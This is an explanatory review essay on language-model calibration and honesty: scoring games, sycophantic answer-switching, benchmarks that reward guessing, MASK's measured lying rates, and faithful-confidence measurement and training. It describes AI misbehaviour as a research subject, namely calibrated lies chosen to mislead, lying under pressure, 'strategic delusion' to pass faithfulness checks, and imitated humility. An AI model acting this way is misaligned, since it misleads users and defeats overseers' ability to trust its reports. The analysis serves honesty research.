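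In the later paper, with more models, Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between answer formats (P = 0.08). If models were checking whether they had stored a fact, we would expect an advantage on factual questions, since Ashuach and colleagues' probes had a small advantage on trivia but not on mathematics. Either the games are too noisy to show such a small difference, or the models' choices depend on something other than the signal those probes found.

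### Avoiding an answer it can't see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict what it would say. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't include the previous answer. Sometimes that answer was actually right, because the aim is only to see whether the model avoids repeating it.

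Any change of wording can alter a model's answer, so Ackerman also ran a version saying that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version).

If a model changed 10% of its answers in the neutral version and 40% in the game, it would score 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1.

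Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They could also have changed answers by picking at random, choosing implausible options, or producing noisier output. To test for these, Ackerman checked whether models still beat chance on questions they had first got wrong, whether they tended to switch to their second choice from the baseline, and whether their entropy stayed the same or fell. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both multiple-choice sets.

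A model could still succeed at this game using the question alone. A reader told that somebody answered wrongly might guess that they picked the most tempting option, and move to the next most tempting. A useful further control would be to tell a model that a different model had answered wrongly. The game also tests a different ability from the one calibration is supposed to reveal, since a model can predict its answer without knowing whether that answer is right.

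### Giving models their own scores

In Ackerman's games, the models had to work out their own chances. In *MIRROR*, the independent researcher Wang (2026) tested whether models would act on their chances when given them. The benchmark covers 16 models and about 250,000 evaluation instances, counting each combination of model, question, format and condition separately.

Wang first measured each model's accuracy on 5,000 questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. The models also made choices about these questions. In one format, a right answer earned 3 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and skipping earned 1. A model with probability p of being right earns an average of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points by answering, so it should answer if p is above 50%.

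In another format, models bet between 1 and 10 points on their answers. If a model has probability p of being correct, its expected gain from a bet of w points is w(2p − 1), so the best bet is 10 whenever p is above 50%, whether the model is 60% or 95% sure. Wang acknowledges that this scoring rule is not strictly proper, but treats the bets as probabilities when calculating expected calibration error (ECE). The resulting ECE values, which range from 0.083 to 0.526, therefore partly count sensible betting as miscalibration.

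The main experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. Wang called a domain weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that a model handled itself and got wrong.

| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own scores | 0.600 |
| Its own scores in the prompt | 0.605 |
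| Its scores, plus an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside program routes the work using the scores | 0.143 |

The scores in the prompt were a version of the topic table. They didn't change the models' choices until the models were instructed to act on them, and even then the improvement was modest. A model's failure to delegate is therefore poor evidence that it lacks information about itself, because these models had that information in the prompt.

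The large drop in the last row is partly built into the measure, because parts that the program sends elsewhere don't count as failures. A program that sent everything elsewhere would have no failures. The reduction also ranges from about 53% to 76% across Wang's analyses. A better measure is how many parts ended up right. Sending parts elsewhere raised the success rate from 37.3% to 47.5% even when the substitute was right only about half the time, although the model would have got 38.7% of those parts right itself.

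Wang concludes that safer agents will come from outside controls rather than better self-knowledge. The experiment supports using a topic table to route work, but it provides little evidence on whether a model can recognise the particular questions it will miss, because every score was an average over a whole domain.

### "Are you sure?"

In conversation, a model often has to choose whether to stand by an answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same first answer, with "You are wrong!". The table shows how many right answers each model abandoned and how many wrong ones it corrected.

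| Model | Right at first | Abandoned / corrected after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned / corrected after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its right answers after a mild question but only 23% after a flat contradiction. If its confidence in each answer had determined whether it abandoned that answer, the contradiction should have led it to abandon at least as many. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that models have learned different conversational habits for the two phrases.

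Changing an answer when a user objects can be reasonable, since the user may know something the model doesn't. But a model that acted on its confidence would give up its least confident answers first. Saadat and Nemzer report only totals, so we can't tell whether the models abandoned the answers they had been least confident in.

They did ask for a confidence from 1 to 100 in a third run. A right answer added the stated number to the model's score and a wrong one subtracted it. They describe Gemini's score of 13,795 as a sign of good calibration, but a model that always gave 100 and got the same 169 questions right would have scored 13,800. Gemini's score is therefore little evidence that it was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

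If GPT-5.2 and Claude, the two models that gave way most, had always reported a confidence of 100, they would have scored 6,600 and 6,200 points, and no other constant would have done better. They scored 8,543 and 7,876, so their confidence must have been higher, on average, on right answers than on wrong ones. They still abandoned dozens of right answers when challenged.

### When guessing pays

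Poor choices may also reflect what training rewards. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through post-training because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model is 30% sure of a birthday. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing averages 0.3 points and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should guess, even if it is only 1% sure. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing at 30% averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the model should decline to answer.

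Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what a guess at 30% confidence is worth under different penalties.

| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 30% guess | Better choice |
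|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Decline |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Decline |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

A model could estimate its confidence accurately and still answer every question, even when it is only 30% sure. An observer who saw only the answers couldn't distinguish this model from one with no sense of its own uncertainty.

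In a companion post, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks first by accuracy, but with a 1-point penalty for each error it would average −0.51 points per question and the newer one −0.04. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen by about 12 percentage points. The newer model's accuracy is only 2 points lower, which suggests that it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, though it could have picked these out by how obscure they were.

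Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a test in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They report that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse, because these rewards don't penalise guessing. They had models state a numerical confidence after reasoning and added a Brier score for that number to the reward, which improved both accuracy and calibration.

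The incentive argument fits the reluctance of OpenAI's models to delegate, but it doesn't explain why Grok 3 handed questions to a teammate that was nearly always wrong. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 abandoned right answers, which would lose points under any of these rules.

Researchers could also better test whether models use their confidence by asking the same questions with stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that acts on its confidence should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises and get a larger share of those it answers right. A model that went only by how obscure each question looked would show the same pattern, so the test would still need an outside predictor for comparison.

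## Why honesty researchers made calibration part of honesty

Researchers used calibration as a measure of reliability long before anyone connected it with honesty. The Brier score dates from 1950 and was designed to grade weather forecasts. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were often overconfident when they classified images. Nobody called those networks dishonest, because a classifier isn't trying to communicate. The reason to calibrate them was practical. If a classifier's confidence was reliable, a hospital could send a scan to a doctor whenever the classifier was unsure.

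In 2021, three documents on AI safety discussed calibration and honesty together. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) divided the field into withstanding hazards, identifying hazards ("monitoring"), steering AI systems, and reducing the hazards of deploying AI systems. It placed both calibration and honesty under monitoring, because people can monitor a model better if its outputs reflect what it knows and doesn't know. On this view, they are different properties that serve the same purpose.

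Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew a sharper line. They call a system truthful if the things it states are true, and honest if it states only things it believes:

Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

*Truthful AI* treats calibration as part of truthfulness. It describes a "broadly truthful" system as one that doesn't lie or use true statements to mislead people, and that is clear, cooperative, well calibrated, self-aware and open about the limits of its knowledge. The researchers thought this too vague to enforce, so they proposed a narrower standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This left calibration as an extra property for evaluators to test.

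Two months later, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) made calibration part of honesty in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their basic requirement for honesty was accurate information with calibrated confidence, so that, for example, the assistant is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. They also wanted something like self-knowledge. The assistant should be honest about its own abilities and knowledge, and "ideally" about its internal state, as far as that information was available to it. Imitating the responses of someone who seems humble and honest was "not sufficient".

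They didn't think honesty was fundamentally separate from the other two aims. People value honesty, so an assistant that served their interests would be honest anyway. They listed it separately as a practical matter, because it is important and distinct enough to need its own attention.

In 2022, Lin and colleagues defined an honest model as one that can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. Kadavath and colleagues used honesty as an umbrella term for five overlapping ideas and said these did not form a precise taxonomy.

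| Source | What honesty covers | Where calibration fits |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Stating only what the system believes | Outside honesty, under broad truthfulness |
| Askell and colleagues | Accurate information, and openness about the system's own knowledge and abilities | Part of the basic requirement |
| Lin and colleagues | Communicating whatever the model represents internally | One component of training a model to be honest |
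| Kadavath and colleagues | Truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability, non-deceptiveness | One of the five ideas |

These definitions lead to different conclusions in simple cases. A model that firmly believes something false and states it with 95% confidence is honest according to Evans and colleagues, but it doesn't meet Askell and colleagues' standard.

### The case for including calibration

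Suppose a user asks when a minor battle took place. The model's best guess is 1743, to which it assigns a 60% probability, and it replies, "The battle took place in 1743." The model hasn't lied, because it rates the statement as probably true, but the user will take the date as settled. If the model makes ten such statements, the user will expect about ten to be true, but only about six will be. Evans and colleagues suggested that a statement with a better than even chance of being true might still be unacceptable if its wording implied much more confidence than it deserved.

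This seems to be the best reason for including some form of confidence in honesty. A rule against stating what you don't believe treats belief as all or nothing, but the model in the example has a degree of belief and misrepresents it. The example only shows that the model should say "60%" when its own confidence is 60%. Calibration also requires its 60% guesses to be right 60% of the time.

Calibration is also easier to check than honesty. An evaluator has to know what a system believed to tell whether it lied, and Evans and colleagues saw several obstacles to that. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might make one so hard to interpret that nobody could say what it believed. A false statement might also come from a network of AI systems in which no identifiable system said anything it didn't believe, much as a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat a claim that her colleagues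 know is untrue. Testing calibration avoids these difficulties because it requires only the system's stated probabilities and the right answers. Askell and colleagues considered honesty more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, so they thought some honesty training, including calibration training, might need little human input.

Lin and colleagues made the argument that matters most for advanced AI, which is that calibrated confidence would be valuable on questions with no known answer, such as economic forecasts or open problems in science. But nobody can measure calibration on an open problem until someone solves it, so people would have to trust that a model trained to be calibrated on checkable questions is also calibrated on the others.

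Kadavath and colleagues studied self-knowledge partly to test whether honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones and from one domain to another, because they were worried about systems that have knowledge or insight that humans lack. Researchers can verify whether a model knows the answer to a trivia question. If a model trained to report this in one domain also reports it accurately in others, there is some hope that a more capable model would report what it knows where nobody can verify it. Calibration was their starting point, a way to "bootstrap towards self-knowledge".

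Lin and colleagues also hoped that an honest model with a misinformed or malign internal state could tell people about it, so that they could act on the information. This depends on the model having access to that state and being willing to report it, and a calibration test measures neither directly.

### Calibrated lies

Evans and colleagues gave an example of how a calibrated system can deceive. A system makes ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false, and gives each 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has slightly understated its confidence in the nine true statements and badly misled people about the false one, which it could have chosen in order to mislead them.

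Measuring discrimination would expose the system in this example, because its confidence is the same for true and false statements and so its AUROC is 0.5. A rare lie among many honest answers is harder to detect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives 90% confidence to 200 of its answers, 180 of which are right. If it then tells one deliberate lie with 90% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises by less than 0.001, and no measure that averages over a thousand answers would change much. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who is truthful enough to win everyone's trust and then lies once when the stakes are high.

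Calibration can also come from imitating a calibrated person, which Lin and colleagues called "a certain kind of dishonesty". They thought GPT-3 was unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence if it was well calibrated on diverse questions after training. Their arithmetic tests make it unlikely that GPT-3 was copying people, but it could still have based its confidence on how hard the sums looked. This wouldn't be deceptive, but its confidence would reveal less about what it could do than if it had assessed its own abilities directly.

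Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, went further and separated honesty from accuracy altogether. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples is built around a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They ask the model about the claim neutrally three times to find out what it believes, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. In a separate prompt, they give it a reason to say something false, for example in a text that could mislead an audience. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie. Whether the belief is true affects only the accuracy score.

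In Ren and colleagues' main comparison of ten models, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The researchers concluded that honesty depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on capability. The prompts were written to provoke lies, so these rates don't show how often the models lie in ordinary use. The scoring also relies on a language model to work out what each response claimed, and the final results agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples.

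Ren and colleagues group calibration with research on reliability and truthfulness, and argue that many tests meant to measure honesty instead measure how much a model knows. The same criticism applies to expected calibration error (ECE), because an overconfident model's ECE falls as its accuracy improves, even though the model is no more candid.

However, their benchmark, MASK, would miss the problem with the battle of 1743 because it treats belief as all or nothing. By that standard, a model that is 60% sure of a date but states it as a certainty has not lied, as long as it gives the same date whenever someone asks. MASK detects statements that contradict what a model says under neutral conditions, while calibration tests detect confidence that the model's record doesn't justify.

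### Sincere mistakes

A model can also be badly calibrated without being dishonest. If it learned medicine from an outdated textbook, it might give wrong answers with great confidence and be reporting its confidence exactly as it is. Writing "internal confidence" for the model's own estimate, before it puts anything into words, we can split the error in its stated confidence into two parts:

stated confidence − accuracy = (stated confidence − internal confidence) + (internal confidence − accuracy).

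The first part is a failure of expression, and the second is the model's failure to judge its own reliability. The four models in the table each answer 60% of a group of questions correctly.

| Case | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | States what it holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and candid | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere but mistaken | 90% | 90% | No | Yes |
| Overclaiming | 60% | 90% | No | No |
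| Errors that cancel out | 90% | 60% | Yes | No |

A calibration test can't distinguish the sincere but mistaken model from the overclaiming one, because it measures only the sum of the two parts. It also gives a perfect score to the model in the last row. A developer could produce that model by noticing that its 90% answers were right only 60% of the time and training it to write "60%" on such answers, without changing its internal estimate. This would help users, even though the model's stated confidence would no longer match that estimate.

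This distinction has led some researchers to study faithful confidence, which is stated confidence that matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not it matches the model's accuracy. Faithful confidence fits Lin and colleagues' definition of honesty better than calibration does. But to study it, researchers have to measure what is going on inside the model, and calibration was attractive because it avoided that difficulty.

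### Measuring faithful confidence

Two papers from June 2026 show how hard this measurement is. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They divided the reasoning into steps and compared how decisive the wording of each step sounded, D, with an estimate of the model's confidence in that step, C:

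faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|.

A language model rated the decisiveness of the wording from 0 to 1, and on short texts its ratings correlated with people's at 0.88. Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways. One combined the network's final-layer activations with the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, and let doubts about earlier steps affect later ones. Another used only token probabilities, counting the model as confident when a few tokens were much more likely than the rest. The third restarted the model from the same point ten times and measured how often the new text agreed with the original step.

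The table shows average results for two of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 6.3% | 11.2% |
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Confidence from activations | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Confidence from repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.70 |

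For DeepSeek's model, decisiveness was close to all three estimates of confidence, so on average the model sounded about as sure as it apparently was. It also got about 94% of the questions wrong. A reader who went by its tone would be badly misled, even though the tone was fairly faithful. (The decisiveness and confidence figures are averages over the steps of reasoning, not ratings of the final answer, so the comparison with accuracy is rough.)

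Estimates of QwQ-32B's internal confidence ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, depending on the method. Across all the models, how decisive a whole chain of reasoning sounded had a correlation of 0.63 with the model's estimated confidence when the estimate used token probabilities, but only 0.10 when it used repeated sampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single signal of uncertainty that they could put into words. If so, the "internal confidence" in the formula above isn't one number, and the question of whether a model reports it faithfully has no single answer.

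The scores also depend on choices of scale. The token-probability method produces a number with no upper limit, which Gani and colleagues divide by 8 and cap at 1. If they had divided by 10, a confidence of 0.80 would have become 0.64, and the model's faithfulness score would have changed although its behaviour hadn't. A model that always used the same tone could also score well. If its confidence were spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9 and its wording were always rated 0.8, its average faithfulness would be 0.95, even though, like the constant forecaster, it didn't distinguish between any two cases. Correlations are therefore more informative than the headline scores.

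Their most useful result comes from comparing two instruction-tuned models with versions fine-tuned on millions of reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the Llama model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after fine-tuning, while the confidence estimated from its activations rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The Qwen model followed the same pattern. Both models learned to write with more hesitation, self-questioning and correction, but showed no sign of becoming less sure. This looks very much like the imitated humility that Askell and colleagues warned about, though that conclusion depends on the activation and token-probability estimates being reasonable measures of confidence.

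Gani and colleagues also tried telling the models to be faithful, using prompts that had made other models' wording more faithful. One prompt told the model that it was well aware of its own confidence. The prompts improved accuracy, but average faithfulness still hardly changed.

### Training for it

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tried training instead of prompting. Their models write an answer with a confidence score after each sentence. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling other answers to the same question and checking how consistently those answers support the sentence. An answer's faithfulness is the share of its sentences whose stated score is close enough to this estimate.

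The models earn a reward for faithful answers, as well as for correct and calibrated ones. What is new is that the model also has to predict how faithful its scores were. If F is the answer's actual faithfulness and P is the model's prediction, the quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (P − F)².

When an answer is more faithful than the average alternative the model produced, the training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose four of an answer's five sentences have faithful scores, so F is 0.8. If the model predicted 0.8, Z is 1 and the advantage doubles. If it predicted 0.3, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. The training doesn't make this adjustment for answers with below-average faithfulness, so a model can't increase its reward by correctly predicting that it did badly.

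Liu and colleagues report that this method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The models trained on a single dataset, but the gains carried over to ten tasks without loss of accuracy. In a second stage, another language model turns the numbers into phrases such as "probably", and people preferred the results to the strongest alternative 96% of the time. They were judging how natural, varied and helpful the wording was, so their preference isn't evidence that the models were more honest.

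The incentive for self-assessment is also fairly weak. If a model always predicted 0.5, P and F could never differ by more than 0.5, so Z would be at least 0.75 and the multiplier would be between 1.75 and 2, while a perfect predictor would always get 2. We therefore need separate evidence that models get better at judging themselves, and Liu and colleagues do report that their method improved this ability.

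Their measure of a model's internal confidence is how far its own answers agree. A model that reports this agreement doesn't show that it has privileged access to what it knows, because a user could draw the same sample. It may still be more honest in a useful sense, because it saves the user from sampling and doesn't claim to be surer than its answers suggest.

Training for faithfulness has a loophole that Evans and colleagues described for honesty in general. If a system gains from saying something false and evaluators check only that its statements match its beliefs, it can pass by coming to believe the falsehood, which they called "strategic delusion". A model trained for faithful confidence could keep saying "100%" and learn to give the same answer every time, so that its measured confidence rises to match. Liu and colleagues' rewards for correct and calibrated answers should discourage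 this, which is a good reason to keep calibration in the training even if the goal is faithfulness.

Gani and colleagues found that internal confidence changes during training. They compared Qwen3 8B with a version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The second model sounded more decisive but had lower confidence, measured by token probabilities, so its wording matched its internal confidence more closely. It scored 0.785 for faithfulness on Humanity's Last Exam, against 0.546 for Qwen3 8B. Nobody had trained it to be faithful, so a high score doesn't show that a model has learned to report its own state.

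### How current documents use the idea

Researchers still don't agree on how to define honesty. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) described a long-standing debate over the term. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) separates "epistemic honesty", which covers the limits of a model's knowledge and its ability to express uncertainty, from "interactive honesty", which covers consistent and ethical behaviour towards people. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is accurate, which a sincere but mistaken model can't do.

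Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out the most common framework in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, which reduces the earlier definitions to two requirements. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to recognise what it knows and doesn't know, and self-expression is its ability to convey its knowledge faithfully. These roughly match the two parts of the formula above. A model that is wrong about its own reliability fails on self-knowledge, and one that knows the answer but says something else fails on self-expression.

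The survey treats calibration as a test of self-knowledge, alongside tests of whether models recognise unanswerable questions and whether their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This is the weakest part of the framework, because a table of past accuracy by topic could pass the calibration test, while a model with excellent self-knowledge could fail it by expressing its confidence poorly. Cacioli's small Gemma model, for example, gave almost every answer near-maximum confidence, although its activations contained much better information about which answers were right.

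AI companies have written this idea into the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence, and sets a near-absolute rule against lying. This follows the approach of Askell and colleagues, who treated calibration as part of honesty about four years earlier.

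OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has a rule about expressing uncertainty that is separate from its rule against lying. The 2025 versions rank the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Evans and colleagues had noted that a system that never states anything is trivially honest, but under this ranking silence is worse than a hedged right answer. The ranking depends only on a response's wording and whether it is right, not on what the model believed, so a model could do well by hedging on every question that looked hard.

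### If the confidence comes from the question

Some reasons for including calibration in honesty don't depend on self-knowledge. Users benefit from a warning that an answer is probably wrong, whether the model bases it on its memory or on the obscurity of the topic. A doctor who has no test results for a patient can honestly say that the chance of a disease is 20%, because that is the rate among similar patients. She would be dishonest only if she implied that she had examined the patient. The rule against overclaiming therefore still applies without self-knowledge, and a model's stated confidence can still be faithful, since the model can accurately report an estimate based entirely on how hard the question looked.

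But cue-based confidence can keep a model from overclaiming on average without helping people find its errors. If a model is right about 60% of questions on the dates of minor battles and says "60%" for each one, people can't tell which dates are wrong. Askell and colleagues also wanted the assistant to be honest about its own level of knowledge, whereas this model would be reporting how models like it usually perform on such questions.

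The argument from checkability holds only in part. Researchers could still verify calibration, and developers could still train for it easily. But they would be checking a forecast of difficulty, which can be very accurate even in a model that lies whenever it has a reason to. Kadavath and colleagues said that their work didn't address models that learn to deceive, and that intentional deception would undermine simple trends in honest self-evaluation.

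The hope that self-knowledge can test how honesty generalises is weakened most. If a model learned on trivia to recognise obscure names, its success on new trivia would show that the cue carries over, but not whether the model reports what it knows. Ashuach and colleagues found a small model-side signal on factual questions, which gives that hope some support. But they found no such signal in mathematics, which has many of the open problems where people would most need a model's confidence.

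Kadavath and colleagues also pointed out that their analysis couldn't separate the truth from what humans say, and that some of the most interesting questions about honesty concern systems whose knowledge conflicts with ours or goes beyond it. For such systems, cues about difficulty could be misleading. A model that had learned to be unsure about unsolved problems would give low confidence to its solution of one even if the solution was right. No calibration test on questions with known answers would reveal that the model was understating what it knew.
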